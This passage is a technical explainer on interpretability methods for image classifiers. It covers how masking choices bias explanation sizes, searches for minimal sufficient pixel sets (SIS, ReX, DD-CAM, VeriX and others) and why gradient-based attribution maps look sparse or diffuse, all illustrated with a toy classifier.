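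Transformers can show this bias too. The brain-scan classifier that leaned towards "healthy" on images with blacked-out patches was a vision transformer. Sridhar and colleagues also tried an attention mask, which stops the network's layers from using the hidden patches, much like dropping tokens. On one of their medical image datasets, this barely reduced the bias. They note that nobody yet knows how the bias depends on the architecture and the variety of the training images.

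For convolutional networks, Chanchal and colleagues propose ConvAD, which tracks the internal values that come from masked pixels and repeatedly sets them to zero as the signal passes through the layers. When nothing is masked, the network's output is unchanged. Filters that straddle the mask's border still mix values from both sides, so some information leaks across. Zero is still a replacement value, but it is more natural inside the network, where many units output zero when they detect nothing.

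In most tests, ConvAD's sets kept their label on solid-colour backgrounds more often than sets found with fixed fills. No fixed fill was consistently best. In a photograph of an ibex, ConvAD's set included part of the animal, while the sets from four fixed fills lay entirely outside it. This is weaker evidence than the background results, because a network may well rely on the rocks around an ibex.

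### Correcting the output

Dropping tokens and ConvAD both require access to the network's internals. Sridhar and colleagues argue that this is often unnecessary, because much of the bias is a regular distortion of the final scores. Their method, MCal, leaves the network alone and passes its logits z through a linear correction:

corrected logits = W z + b.

For a classifier with m classes, W is an m × m matrix and b is a vector of length m, so four classes require 20 parameters. The software fits them on pairs of intact and masked images so that the corrected output for the masked image matches the network's label for the intact one. Any local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global optimum, and the runs timed in the paper took at most five seconds. Since the bias grows with the masked area, the full version fits a separate correction for each masked fraction.

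To measure the bias, they compared how often each label occurs before and after masking:

bias = Σ p′(c) × log(p′(c) / p(c)).

The sum runs over all classes c, where p(c) is the share of intact images that receive label c and p′(c) is the share of masked images that do. The bias is 0 when masking leaves these shares unchanged. On one of the three medical image datasets, the bias was 0.170 for the unmodified vision transformer, 0.150 with the attention mask, 0.097 with the mean colour instead of black, and 0.0088 with MCal. With natural logarithms and two equally common labels, 0.170 corresponds to a shift from 50:50 to about 78:22, and 0.0088 to about 57:43. Retraining on masked images gave values between 0.0007 and 0.027 across the three datasets. MCal's advantage over retraining seems to come mainly from its separate corrections for different masked fractions, because a single correction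 for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

These numbers support the claim that a simple correction can remove most of the skew, but they don't show that the corrected output fairly measures the remaining evidence. The bias measure compares only totals, so it would be 0 for a classifier that wrongly changed ten labels to "tumour" and ten to "healthy". The fitting also rewards predicting the original label even when the mask hides the tumour. A sufficient set measured after correction depends on both the network and the correction. Sridhar and colleagues warn of overfitting when there are many classes. With 1,000 classes, W and b would contain about a million numbers.

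### Retraining on masked images

Another answer is to train the network on masked images, so that masked test images resemble its training data. Hooker and colleagues (2019) did this in ROAR ("remove and retrain"), a test for comparing attribution methods. ROAR ranks the pixels of every image with the method under test, masks the top-ranked share in both the training and test images, and trains a new network of the same design on the masked training images. If accuracy falls sharply, the masked pixels held information that the rest of the image could not replace.

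ROAR therefore measures the information left in the data, which can differ from what the original network used. Suppose region E of the toy image shows a road, and most pictures with the label contain one. The original classifier doesn't use E, so it no longer predicts the label when A and B are masked. A new classifier trained without A and B could learn to use the road and remain accurate. ROAR would then rate A and B as unimportant, although the original classifier depends on them. Jain and colleagues object more generally that a finding about the retrained network may not hold for the original.

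They also used retraining differently, hiding a random half of the patches during training. On the ordinary ResNet-50, masking the regions that LIME ranked highest had changed the label about as often as masking random regions. On the retrained network, masking LIME's regions changed the label clearly more often than masking random ones. This is a good option for a developer who has not yet trained a classifier, because they can deploy the network that tolerates masks. The explanation size then describes the deployed network, at least for the kind of mask used in training.

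### How far the size can move

Chanchal and colleagues compared seven ways of hiding pixels by searching for sufficient sets in the same photographs with the same three convolutional networks. The seven were four fixed fills, ConvAD, an earlier internal method called LayerMask, and a cut-down version of LayerMask. The cut-down version produced sets that were on average 241.7% larger than the next largest, or about 3.4 times the size. The researchers regard these sets as poor explanations, but a reader who saw only the percentages might conclude that the networks needed far more of the image.

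Pixel sets of similar size can also contain different pixels. Chanchal and colleagues measured overlap with the Dice score, which is twice the number of shared pixels divided by the sum of the two set sizes. Sets from different fixed fills scored between 0.56 and 0.78, which for two sets of equal size means that they share 56% to 78% of their pixels. These sets overlapped less with ConvAD's, scoring 0.47 or lower.

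Some conclusions hold across different fills. *Minimal Sufficient Views* (2024) used a ResNet-101 to count the separate sufficient sets in ImageNet photographs. With white, black, random and mean fills, the network was less accurate on photographs with only one or two such sets. Accuracy rose further with more sets, most consistently with the mean fill.

Anyone who reports an explanation size should describe the replacement in enough detail for others to reproduce it. For a fixed colour, this means the colour values and whether they were applied before or after preprocessing; for a blur, its strength; and for infilling, the model used. The report should also include the classifier's output on the fully masked image, since the classifier may already give that image the label being explained.

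The next step is to repeat the search with at least one other replacement that is likely to err differently. Blur and the dataset mean pair well because blur leaves some evidence in place, while the mean creates hard edges. For a vision transformer, dropping tokens can substitute for one of them. It also helps to test each set found with one replacement under the other, as Trędowicz and colleagues did with grey and blur. If the sizes are close and the sets pass both tests, the percentage is reasonably secure for those replacements. If the size changes greatly, it is unsettled and should be reported as a range, with the replacement named beside each figure.

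## Finding a small sufficient set

Once a replacement value is chosen, any set of pixels can be tested for sufficiency, but an image has far too many sets to test them all. Every practical method therefore tests a tiny share of them and returns the smallest sufficient set it finds. Methods that search differently can return sets of different sizes for the same classifier, image and replacement value.

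### Removing pixels one at a time

Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *What made you do this?*, search backwards from the whole image. Their method, Sufficient Input Subsets (SIS), requires the classifier's output to reach a chosen threshold. It has two phases:

1. Starting with the whole image, mask each remaining pixel in turn and run the classifier. Permanently mask the pixel whose removal leaves the output highest. Repeat until no pixels are left, and record the order.
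2. Starting with the fully masked image, restore the pixels in reverse order until the output reaches the threshold.

The restored pixels are one sufficient set. SIS then masks this set in the original image and repeats both phases on the remaining pixels until they no longer reach the threshold. The resulting sets have no pixels in common.

On the toy classifier, the first phase runs as follows if the region latest in the alphabet goes first in a tie:

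| Regions still visible | Score after masking each one | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| A, B, C, D, E, F | A 1.0, B 1.0, C 0.7, D 0.9, E 1.0, F 1.0 | F |
| A, B, C, D, E | A 1.0, B 1.0, C 0.7, D 0.9, E 1.0 | E |
| A, B, C, D | A 1.0, B 1.0, C 0.7, D 0.9 | B |
| A, C, D | A 0.4, C 0.7, D 0.9 | D |
| A, C | A 0.3, C 0.6 | C |
| A | A 0 | A |

In the second phase, restoring A gives a score of 0.6, which passes the threshold of 0.5, so the first set is {A}. With A masked, another round finds {B}. Regions C to F then score only 0.4, so the search ends.

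The union of the two sets, {A, B}, is necessary. This is always true of the union, because SIS stops only when masking all the sets lowers the output below the threshold. But the union may be larger than it has to be. With a threshold of 0.4, SIS would add {C, D} as a third set, although masking A, B and C would be enough to lose the label.

SIS also guarantees 1-minimality, meaning that removing any single pixel from a set takes the output below the threshold. Suppose a set has 40 pixels. The first phase compared all 40 ways of removing one pixel and chose the one with the highest output. The second phase tested the resulting 39-pixel set and found its output below the threshold, so the outputs of the other 39 options must be below it too. 1-minimality is weaker than the minimality defined earlier, because removing two or more pixels together might still leave a sufficient set.

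The first phase keeps masking pixels after the output drops below the threshold because the output may rise again. If the fully masked image reaches the threshold, SIS returns no set. Carter and colleagues regard the label in that case as a default decision that no particular part of the image explains.

This testing takes about p²/2 runs of the classifier per set, where p is the number of pixels. The toy example took 21 runs. A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels and takes about 525,000 runs, which a graphics processor can complete in under a minute. An ImageNet photograph of 299 by 299 pixels would take about 4 billion runs.

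Ties can also affect where the pixels lie. In *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, Carter, Jain and colleagues ran the removal phase on CIFAR-10 images until 5% of the pixels were left. For one network, these pixels clustered along the bottom edge. The researchers suspected the fixed tie-breaking rule was the cause, so they repeated the search on 1,000 images, using a tiny amount of random noise to break ties. The remaining pixels were then closer to the centre, which suggests that the clustering came at least partly from the tie-breaking rule rather than the network.

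### Removing pixels in batches

For ImageNet, the same researchers developed Batched Gradient SIS. It uses the gradient of the confidence with respect to the mask to estimate, for all pixels at once, how slightly more masking at each one would affect the confidence. This replaces masking every remaining pixel in turn. The method then masks, in one step, the k pixels expected to lower the confidence least. With k = 100, the first phase needs about 900 gradient evaluations instead of 4 billion model runs, and ten graphics processors handled 32 photographs in one to two minutes.

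The sets it finds are sufficient, because the second phase still runs the classifier and stops only when the confidence reaches the threshold. But they are no longer 1-minimal. In the toy example with k = 2, the search removes E and F, then B and D, and finally A and C. The second phase restores A and C together, so it reports two regions although one would be sufficient.

Gradients can also mislead because they measure only the effect of tiny changes. If two pixels carry the same evidence and either is enough, both may have a gradient near zero, and a single step may remove both. Even with k = 1, the gradient version selected different pixels from ordinary SIS on CIFAR-10, with many more near the edges, although both versions' sets kept at least 99% confidence. The locations of the sufficient pixels therefore depend on the search as well as the network.

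### From large regions to single pixels

ReX, the tool that Kelly and colleagues used for the peacock, starts by dividing the image into four large superpixels and running the classifier with every combination of them masked. It uses the results to calculate a responsibility score for each superpixel. In the standard definition, a region has responsibility 1 if masking it alone changes the label. If masking it changes the label only after at least n other regions have been masked without changing the label, its responsibility is 1/(n + 1).

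Suppose ReX divides the toy image into the superpixels {A, C}, {B, D}, {E} and {F}. Either of the first two is enough on its own to keep the label, so masking one changes the label only if the other is already masked, and both get a responsibility of 1/2. E and F get 0. Region C gets the same score as A here, although C cannot keep the label without A or B.

To separate such regions, ReX divides the superpixels in successful combinations into smaller ones and tests again. It repeats the process from other random divisions, 20 times by default. Pixels that appear repeatedly in successful combinations accumulate responsibility. ReX ranks the pixels by their total responsibility, then restores them as in the peacock example.

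The final set is guaranteed to be sufficient for the chosen replacement value. Its size depends on the ranking, because ReX restores pixels in a fixed order and a useless pixel with a high rank stays in the set. Computing the exact responsibility ranking is NP-complete, so ReX approximates it. Kelly and colleagues therefore describe the resulting sets as approximately minimal. However, ReX needs only the classifier's outputs and can select individual pixels in a photograph, where ordinary SIS would take billions of runs.

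### Looking for several sets at once

Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020), in *One Explanation is Not Enough*, looked for different sufficient sets in the same image. They divided each image into a 7 by 7 grid of patches and required a set to keep at least 90% of the original confidence. Their search method is beam search, which develops several candidate sets in parallel. With a beam width of w, it works like this:

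1. An attribution map supplies the w highest-scoring patches, each of which starts a candidate set.
2. Each candidate produces 15 larger ones by adding, in turn, each of the 15 highest-scoring patches it does not yet contain.
3. The classifier scores all of these, and the best w go on to the next round.
4. The search continues until the candidates reach the required confidence.

With w = 15, each round takes 225 runs, so finding a ten-patch set takes about 2,000. On the 50,000 ImageNet validation images, a VGG network classified 80% of the images from ten patches or fewer, where ten patches cover about 20% of the area. When Shitole and colleagues instead chose patches using heatmaps from Grad-CAM or I-GOS, a mask-optimisation method, ten patches were enough for only about 50% of the images. Both comparisons used the same classifier and patches, so the difference comes from the search.

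The average number of distinct sets per image also rose as the search became wider:

| Search | Sets with no shared patch | Sets sharing at most one patch |
|---|---|---|
| All combinations of the ten top-scoring patches, up to a size limit | 1.56 | 3.16 |
| Beam search, w = 3 | 1.72 | 4.18 |
| Beam search, w = 15 | 1.87 | 4.51 |

These averages don't fit another result in the same paper. Under the widest search, with no overlap allowed, 79% of images had only one set, which would put the average much closer to 1 than to 2. Both results show that some images have several separate sets, but how common this is remains unclear.

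Kelly and colleagues object to the 90% rule because it does not require the original label to score highest. If the original confidence was 30%, a set needs to reach only 27%, and another class could score higher. This can't happen when the original confidence is above about 56%, because 90% of that is more than half the total probability. The objection is fair for less certain labels, and also requiring the original label to score highest would resolve it.

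### Delta debugging

Programmers have long used delta debugging to reduce a large input that crashes a program to a small one that still crashes it. *DD-CAM* (Khadka, Kacker and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to image classifiers, where the reduced set must preserve the label instead of the crash. The search splits the current set in half and masks each half in turn. If the label stays the same, it discards the masked half and repeats the process on the rest. If masking either half changes the label, it splits the set into smaller parts.

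On the toy classifier, masking A, B and C loses the label, but masking D, E and F does not, so the method removes D, E and F. It then splits the remaining regions into {A, B} and {C}. Masking A and B loses the label, but masking C does not, so it removes C. It can also remove A, which leaves B with a score of 0.6. B can't be removed, so the answer is {B}. This took six runs, compared with 21 for the first SIS set. The method returns {B} instead of {A} only because it happened to test A first.

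For M units, the search takes from about M log M runs in favourable cases to M² in the worst case. The resulting set is 1-minimal.

DD-CAM searches over a network's internal units rather than pixels. In a convolutional network, these units are the feature maps of the last convolutional layer, each of which records where in the image the network detected some pattern. In a vision transformer, they are the patch tokens entering the last block, by which point the tokens have exchanged information with one another. DD-CAM averages the selected units into a heatmap. Khadka and colleagues tested whether the units are sufficient, but this does not establish that the highlighted pixels are. A few units may also produce a large highlighted area. The search took an average of 1.5 to 1.9 seconds per image, partly because it reruns only the last part of the network.

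For networks whose last step adds up the units' contributions, DD-CAM tests each unit only once. Khadka and colleagues state that the result is still 1-minimal, but this can fail if some units contribute negatively to the label's score. Suppose three units contribute 0.3, 0.4 and −0.2, for a total of 0.5, and the total must be at least 0.3. Removing the first unit would leave 0.2, so it stays. Removing the second would leave 0.1, so it stays too. Removing the third raises the total to 0.7, so it is dropped. The first unit could now be removed as well, leaving 0.4, but DD-CAM doesn't test it again. A second pass over the remaining units would catch such cases.

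### Optimising a mask

Mask optimisation uses gradients to adjust a soft mask in many small steps. The usual form, which Fong and Vedaldi proposed in 2017, looks for the mask m that maximises

Φ(m ⊗ x) − λ‖m‖₁ − β S(m).

Φ(m ⊗ x) is the classifier's output on the masked image, ‖m‖₁ is the sum of the mask values, which measures the mask's area, and S(m) is a penalty for irregular shapes. The penalty is needed because an unrestricted search tends to find odd patterns that exploit weaknesses of the network. The researcher chooses the weights λ and β.

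The choice of λ partly decides the size of the explanation. In the toy classifier, let each visible region cost λ and leave out the shape penalty. A adds 0.6 to the score, C adds 0.3 and D adds 0.1, and the best mask keeps exactly those regions that are worth more than they cost:

| λ | Best mask | Score | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | {A, C, D} | 1.0 | 3 of 6 |
| 0.2 | {A, C} | 0.9 | 2 of 6 |
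| 0.4 | {A} | 0.6 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.7 | none | 0 | 0 of 6 |

B could replace A in each mask. The classifier is the same in every row, and the last mask is not sufficient. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) makes the general point that output, area and smoothness have no common unit, so there is no clear way to compare masks found with different weights on these terms.

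Their solution is to fix the area. For each area a, the search looks for the smooth mask of that area with the highest output. The explanation is the mask with the smallest area whose output reaches a threshold Φ₀:

a* = min{a : Φ(mₐ ⊗ x) ≥ Φ₀}.

To keep the area at a, the software sorts the mask values and compares them with an ideal list, in which a share 1 − a of the values are zeros and the rest are ones. It adds the squared difference to the loss with a very large weight. This weight has little effect on which mask the software selects, because it only enforces the area.

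In the toy example, the best masks with one, two and three regions score 0.6, 0.9 and 1.0. A threshold of 0.5 gives a size of 1, and a threshold of 1.0 gives a size of 3. The researcher still has to choose a threshold, but "keep the original score" has a clear meaning, unlike "λ = 0.2".

Fong and colleagues tried masks of six areas (5%, 10%, 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%) and required the masked image to reach the original image's pre-softmax score. A reported 20% means that the 20% mask passed and the 10% mask did not, so the true minimum could lie anywhere in between. It could also be lower, because gradient steps may miss the best mask of a given area. The masks must also be smooth, which rules out the scattered pixels that SIS allows. Partial images can score higher than whole ones. For a porcupine, a mask that kept about 15% of the picture scored higher than the full photograph.

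SEAMS, the method of Trędowicz and colleagues, makes the area adjustable again. The software gives each pixel a positive number u and calculates the mask as

M = α · u / mean(u), with values above 1 cut to 1.

Dividing by the mean makes the pixels compete, because a higher value for one lowers the mask everywhere else. The average mask value can't exceed α, the budget. The search adjusts u and α together to minimise

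squared change in the preserved output + 2α.

The 2 plays the same role as λ. If the preserved output is a class probability, losing 0.1 of it adds 0.01 to the loss, as much as an extra 0.5% of the image. Losing the whole probability adds at most 1, as much as a 50% budget, so the best mask cannot have a budget above 50%, even if preserving the output requires more. The limit is lower for uncertain labels. In a photograph of a sundae, the network assigned "ice cream" a probability of 0.47. Losing all of it would add 0.22 to the loss, which limits the best mask's budget to 11%.

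The budgets in the experiments were far below these limits. Averaged over ten images, they ranged from 1.0% to 1.7% across four networks when the search preserved the class probability. On the smallest vision transformer, the average rose from 1.7% to 8.6% when the search instead preserved the network's internal summary of the whole image. A richer target probably needs more pixels, but the two averages aren't directly comparable. The summary consists of hundreds of numbers, so its squared change has a different scale, and the weight of 2 represents a different trade-off.

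Trędowicz and colleagues report that longer searches give sparser masks. A run of 500 steps took 49 seconds per image and a run of 50 steps took 5 seconds, while the fixed-area method of Fong and colleagues took 40 seconds in the same comparison. SEAMS runs with different random seeds gave somewhat different masks. On the small vision transformer, the area shared by two masks averaged 62% of the area they covered together.

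### Searching with proofs

All the methods so far test a set by running the classifier on particular masked images. A verifier instead calculates with ranges of values rather than single values to prove the every-value guarantee described earlier. It usually lets each free pixel differ from its original value by at most a fixed amount, ε.

In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a network whose three inputs have original values 0, 1 and 1. They fix the second and third inputs and let the first take any value from 0 to 1. One unit in the next layer multiplies the inputs by 2, 2 and 1 and adds the results, so its value lies between 3 and 5. Carrying such ranges through the network puts the score of class 1 between 15 and 22 and that of class 2 between 46 and 55. Class 2 therefore always scores higher, so fixing the second and third inputs guarantees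 the label "class 2".

If the ranges overlap, the label may still be safe, because simple range calculations overestimate how far the scores can change. A more thorough verifier divides the problem into smaller cases and calculates tighter ranges for each. In the worst case, the number of cases grows exponentially with the size of the network.

*VeriX* (2022) turns this into a search. It starts with all pixels fixed and goes through them once. At each pixel, the verifier checks whether the label would still be guaranteed if that pixel were also free. If so, *VeriX* permanently removes the pixel from the explanation, and otherwise keeps it.

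One pass is enough here, unlike in DD-CAM's shortcut. Freeing more pixels only adds to the images that the guarantee must cover, so an image that already changes the label will still be among them later. A pixel that had to stay fixed therefore still has to stay fixed at the end, and the set is strictly minimal, provided that the verifier always returns an answer. A different order of pixels may lead to a smaller set, but as Boumazouza and colleagues point out, choosing a good order requires knowing which pixels matter, which is what the explanation is meant to show.

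The pass needs one proof per pixel, so a 224 by 224 image takes 50,176 proofs, or about 14 hours at one second each. VeriX+, the successor described in *Efficiently Computing Compact Formal Explanations* (2024), reduces the number by trying to free whole batches of pixels and splitting a batch only when the proof fails. Boumazouza and colleagues go further and treat the choice of pixels as a packing problem. They calculate the most that freeing each pixel could reduce the winning class's lead, then free as many pixels as possible while keeping the sum of these reductions within that lead.

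In the toy classifier, the lead over the threshold is 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.5. Since max(A, B) is never less than A, a verifier can assign the whole 0.6 to A and nothing to B. Freeing C lowers the guaranteed score by 0.3, freeing D lowers it by 0.1, and freeing E and F doesn't change it. Freeing everything except A therefore lowers it by 0.4, which is less than the lead, so {A} is guaranteed to be sufficient. A verifier might instead use the fact that max(A, B) is never less than the average of A and B, which assigns 0.3 to each. It can then free D, E, F and only one of A, B and C without exceeding the lead, so the explanation has two regions. This second explanation of the same classifier is larger only because the bound is looser.

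#### How large the guaranteed sets are

Bassan and colleagues speed up the proofs by merging similar units into a smaller network whose output ranges always contain the original network's outputs, so any set that suffices for the small network also suffices for the original. When a proof fails on the small network, the software checks whether the original network changes its label. If it doesn't, the software restores some of the merged units and tries again.

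They compared this with the standard one-pass search under the same time limits:

| Dataset | Time limit per image | Standard search | With merged units |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits, 784 pixels) | 100 seconds | 409 pixels | 204 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 (1,024 pixels) | 1,000 seconds | 449 pixels | 308 pixels |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 10,000 seconds | 502 pixels | 231 pixels |

With enough time, both searches find the same set. These averages differ because the slower search ran out of time before processing every pixel, so they partly measure computing speed. Without a time limit, the faster version took about two minutes per digit and nearly three hours per traffic sign.

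Bassan and colleagues also tried to prove that the sets found by SIS were sufficient throughout the region. They succeeded for 22% of the digits, 6% of the traffic signs and none of the CIFAR-10 images. The SIS sets are still valid by SIS's own criterion, which only requires them to be sufficient with one replacement value.

Guaranteed sets tend to be larger because the label must hold for every allowed value of the pixels outside the set. Loose bounds and time limits also add pixels that a perfect verifier would leave out. De Palma and colleagues show the effect of time limits on a small classifier with nine inputs. The standard search returns inputs 6, 7 and 9, but the verifier found a change of label only for input 6. It ran out of time on inputs 7 and 9, so those two may not matter.

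A narrow perturbation range has the opposite effect. If every free region of the toy image can lose up to 40% of its value, the score can't fall below 0.6, so the empty set is enough. If the regions can lose up to 60%, the score can fall to 0.4, but fixing C alone keeps it at 0.58 or above. {C} is then a guaranteed explanation, although C scores only 0.3 when everything else is masked. The size of a verified set is therefore hard to interpret unless ε is also given.

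#### How large the networks can be

*Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) reports that verifiers can now routinely check whether moderately large convolutional networks, including ResNets, resist small changes, while transformers remain difficult. Explanation methods can't yet handle networks as large because each explanation requires many proofs. In *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025), VeriX's running time grew with the number of pixels, since each pixel needs its own check, but only moderately with the number of layers. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that VeriX failed on most image tasks when the networks had 200 units in each hidden layer and the free pixels could take any value.

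De Palma and colleagues explained a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLU units by reusing work from earlier proofs and accepting that many pixels would remain undecided.

Other methods with guarantees avoid the pixel-by-pixel search, but their explanations can be large in a different way. *Neuron Activation-based Computation of Logical Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* uses logical formulas to describe whole regions of images that share a label. Each formula can take up tens or hundreds of megabytes, so it may be useful to another program but hardly to a person.

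The smallest guaranteed set is much easier to find in networks that add up a separate contribution from each input, because the number of proofs needed grows only in proportion to the number of inputs. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* proves that this advantage disappears in general once the network also contains terms that combine a small, fixed number of inputs. Ordinary image classifiers combine pixels from the first layer onwards, so finding their smallest guaranteed set remains impractical.

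### Comparing the searches

A developer who can only send images to a classifier and read its outputs can use SIS for small images and ReX for large ones. Access to gradients allows faster searches, and proofs require access to the full network. In the table, p is the number of pixels, k the number removed per step, w the beam width and M the number of internal units.

| Method | Access needed | Cost per image | Guarantee | Kind of minimality |
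|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIS | Outputs | About p²/2 runs per set | Reaches the threshold with the chosen replacement | No single pixel can be removed |
| Batched Gradient SIS | Gradients | About p/k gradient evaluations per set | Reaches the threshold with the chosen replacement | None guaranteed |
| ReX | Outputs | Repeated tests of region combinations, from 20 random starts by default | Keeps the top label with the chosen replacement | Approximate |
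| Beam search | Outputs and an attribution map | 15w runs per added patch | Keeps 90% of the confidence, but not always the top label | Approximate, in whole patches |
| DD-CAM | Internal signals | M log M to M² partial runs | Selected units keep the top label | No single unit can be removed, except possibly in the one-pass version |
| Fixed-area masks | Gradients | 1,600 steps for each area | Reaches the threshold with blur, if any tested area does | Smallest successful area among those tested |
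| SEAMS | Gradients | 6,000 passes in a 500-step run | None; the loss only discourages changes in the output | None; the size depends on the weight on α |
| VeriX and successors | Full network | Up to one proof per pixel | Keeps the label for every allowed value of the free pixels | Minimal if every proof reaches an answer |

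## Why some methods give sparse maps and others diffuse ones

Several of the searches described so far start from an attribution map, and many people look only at the map. Different methods can produce maps that hardly resemble one another for the same network and photograph, so the differences come from the methods' formulas. *Toward Interpretable Machine Learning* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) describes maps made by covering parts of the image as coarse, Integrated Gradients maps as very fine mixtures of positive and negative pixels, and maps from layer-wise relevance propagation as fine but concentrated on whole features of an object. According to *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?* (Kares, Speith and colleagues, 2025), LIME marks separate segments, while Guided Backpropagation mostly traces edges.

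Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, trace the differences between methods to five choices: what counts as the absence of a feature, the reference image, the path from the reference to the real image, the distribution of altered images, and the quantity a method passes back through the network. They cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings of the features.

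### Masking one region at a time

The most direct method masks one region, runs the classifier and records the drop in its output:

attribution of region i = f(x) − f(x with region i masked).

Here x is the image and f is the output to be explained. On the toy classifier, this gives 0, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0 for regions A to F. It misses the strongest evidence, A and B, because either region can substitute for the other. The map is sparse, marking only C and D, but together they score 0.4, which is not enough for the label.

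Masking A and B together would lower the score by 0.6 and reveal them. In a photograph, the result therefore depends on the size of the masked patch. A small patch may hide only one of two copies of the same evidence. A large patch may hide both, but every pixel under it gets the same score, so the map consists of blocks. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) shows the same block pattern in maps from Feature Permutation, a related method, applied to patches of 16 by 16 pixels.

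### Plain gradients and SmoothGrad

The plain gradient is the rate at which the class score S would change if a pixel changed very slightly:

M(x) = ∂S/∂x.

One backward pass through the network gives the gradient at every pixel. The resulting maps are usually speckled, and Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, suggest that this is because the gradients don't vary smoothly from one image to the next. Most image networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs on unchanged, and ordinary training does not force the gradients of such a network to be smooth. To show this, they gradually added noise to an image, keeping it too faint to see. The network classified every version correctly, but the gradient at a single pixel fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest gradient in the image.

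Smilkov and colleagues also say that the speckles may be accurate and that the network may depend on scattered pixels. SIS can find sufficient sets of scattered pixels, so a map's speckled appearance doesn't show that it is inaccurate.

A gradient can also be zero where there is strong evidence. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). As x rises from 0 to 1, the output rises from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, although x is the only reason the output is 1. This effect, called saturation, can remove the strongest evidence from a map while leaving weaker evidence in it.

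The toy classifier has a similar difficulty. With everything visible, raising A would raise the score, but lowering A would not lower it because B is still there, so there is no single correct gradient at that point. If ties go to A, the gradients are 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.

The display can make a gradient map look sparser than it is. Smilkov and colleagues found that a few pixels often have far higher gradients than the rest. If the brightest colour is set to the highest value, almost the whole map may look black. They therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, which changes the picture considerably without changing the classifier or the attribution method.

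SmoothGrad, their remedy for the speckles, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the maps:

SmoothGrad(x) = (1/n) × [M(x + noise₁) + … + M(x + noiseₙ)].

"SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise" recommends averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image, using noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values, and reports little change beyond 50 samples. If a pixel's gradient is positive in about half the samples and negative in the other half, the values largely cancel. With 50 independent samples, the average is typically about 14% of the size of a single gradient, since random errors shrink with the square root of the number of samples. Pixels whose gradients keep the same sign stay bright. If software takes absolute values before averaging, the gradients can't cancel and the background stays grey.

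Averaging can also spread attribution. In the toy example, noise breaks the tie between A and B in favour of each about half the time. Each therefore averages 0.3, and SmoothGrad gives 0.3, 0.3, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0. This map is more diffuse than the plain gradient but more informative, because it includes B.

Smilkov and colleagues compared maps by eye for a random sample of 200 images and found SmoothGrad's consistently more coherent than those of plain gradients and Integrated Gradients. This is evidence that SmoothGrad's maps are easier to read, but it doesn't show that the networks used the highlighted pixels. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU during the backward pass, gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background.

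### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method of Sundararajan and colleagues, deals with saturation by collecting gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image x′, often black, and leads in a straight line to the real image x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

The integral is the average gradient for pixel i along the path. Software approximates it with 20 to 300 gradient calculations. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the difference between the input and the baseline, which is 2, gives 1, the full change in the output.

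Each step along the Integrated Gradients path changes the output by a small amount, which the method divides among the pixels according to their gradients. These amounts always add up to f(x) − f(x′), so the method has sum-to-output completeness. With a zero baseline, it gives the toy map used earlier to illustrate this property: 0.6, 0, 0.3, 0.1, 0, 0.

B again gets zero because of the tie rule. A and B rise together from 0 to 1, so they are tied at every point on the path. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes that methods of this kind are well defined if the gradient exists and is continuous, which ReLU and maximum functions don't guarantee. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that Integrated Gradients treats interchangeable inputs alike. A rule that split ties evenly would also do so here, giving A and B 0.3 each.

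The lopsided result can also occur without an exact tie. If A were 1 and B were 0.99, A would be larger all along the path and receive the whole 0.6 under any tie rule. Integrated Gradients can therefore concentrate the attribution on the stronger of two nearly equal pieces of evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss a similar case with the minimum of two inputs, where their method credits one input and Shapley values split the credit equally. They call the choice between these results somewhat subjective.

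#### Pixels that match the baseline

The factor (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) also makes maps sparser. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that it is zero for any input that equals its baseline value, whatever the gradient. With a black baseline, black pixels always get zero attribution. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if black is encoded as zero and the method multiplies by the pixel values, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background. With a grey baseline, pixels of that same grey would get zero instead.

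The effect shows up in measurements by Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*. They used the Gini index, a measure of sparsity that is 0 when all pixels have equal scores and close to 1 when a single pixel has the whole total. For each dataset, they computed plain gradients and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline on the same network and the same 1,000 test images:

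| Dataset | Gini, plain gradients | Gini, Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| ImageNette (ten classes from ImageNet) | 0.51 | 0.63 |

The gap is largest on Fashion-MNIST, whose images have large black backgrounds. At least part of the extra sparsity there probably comes from the black pixels and has little to do with how the network reaches its decision.

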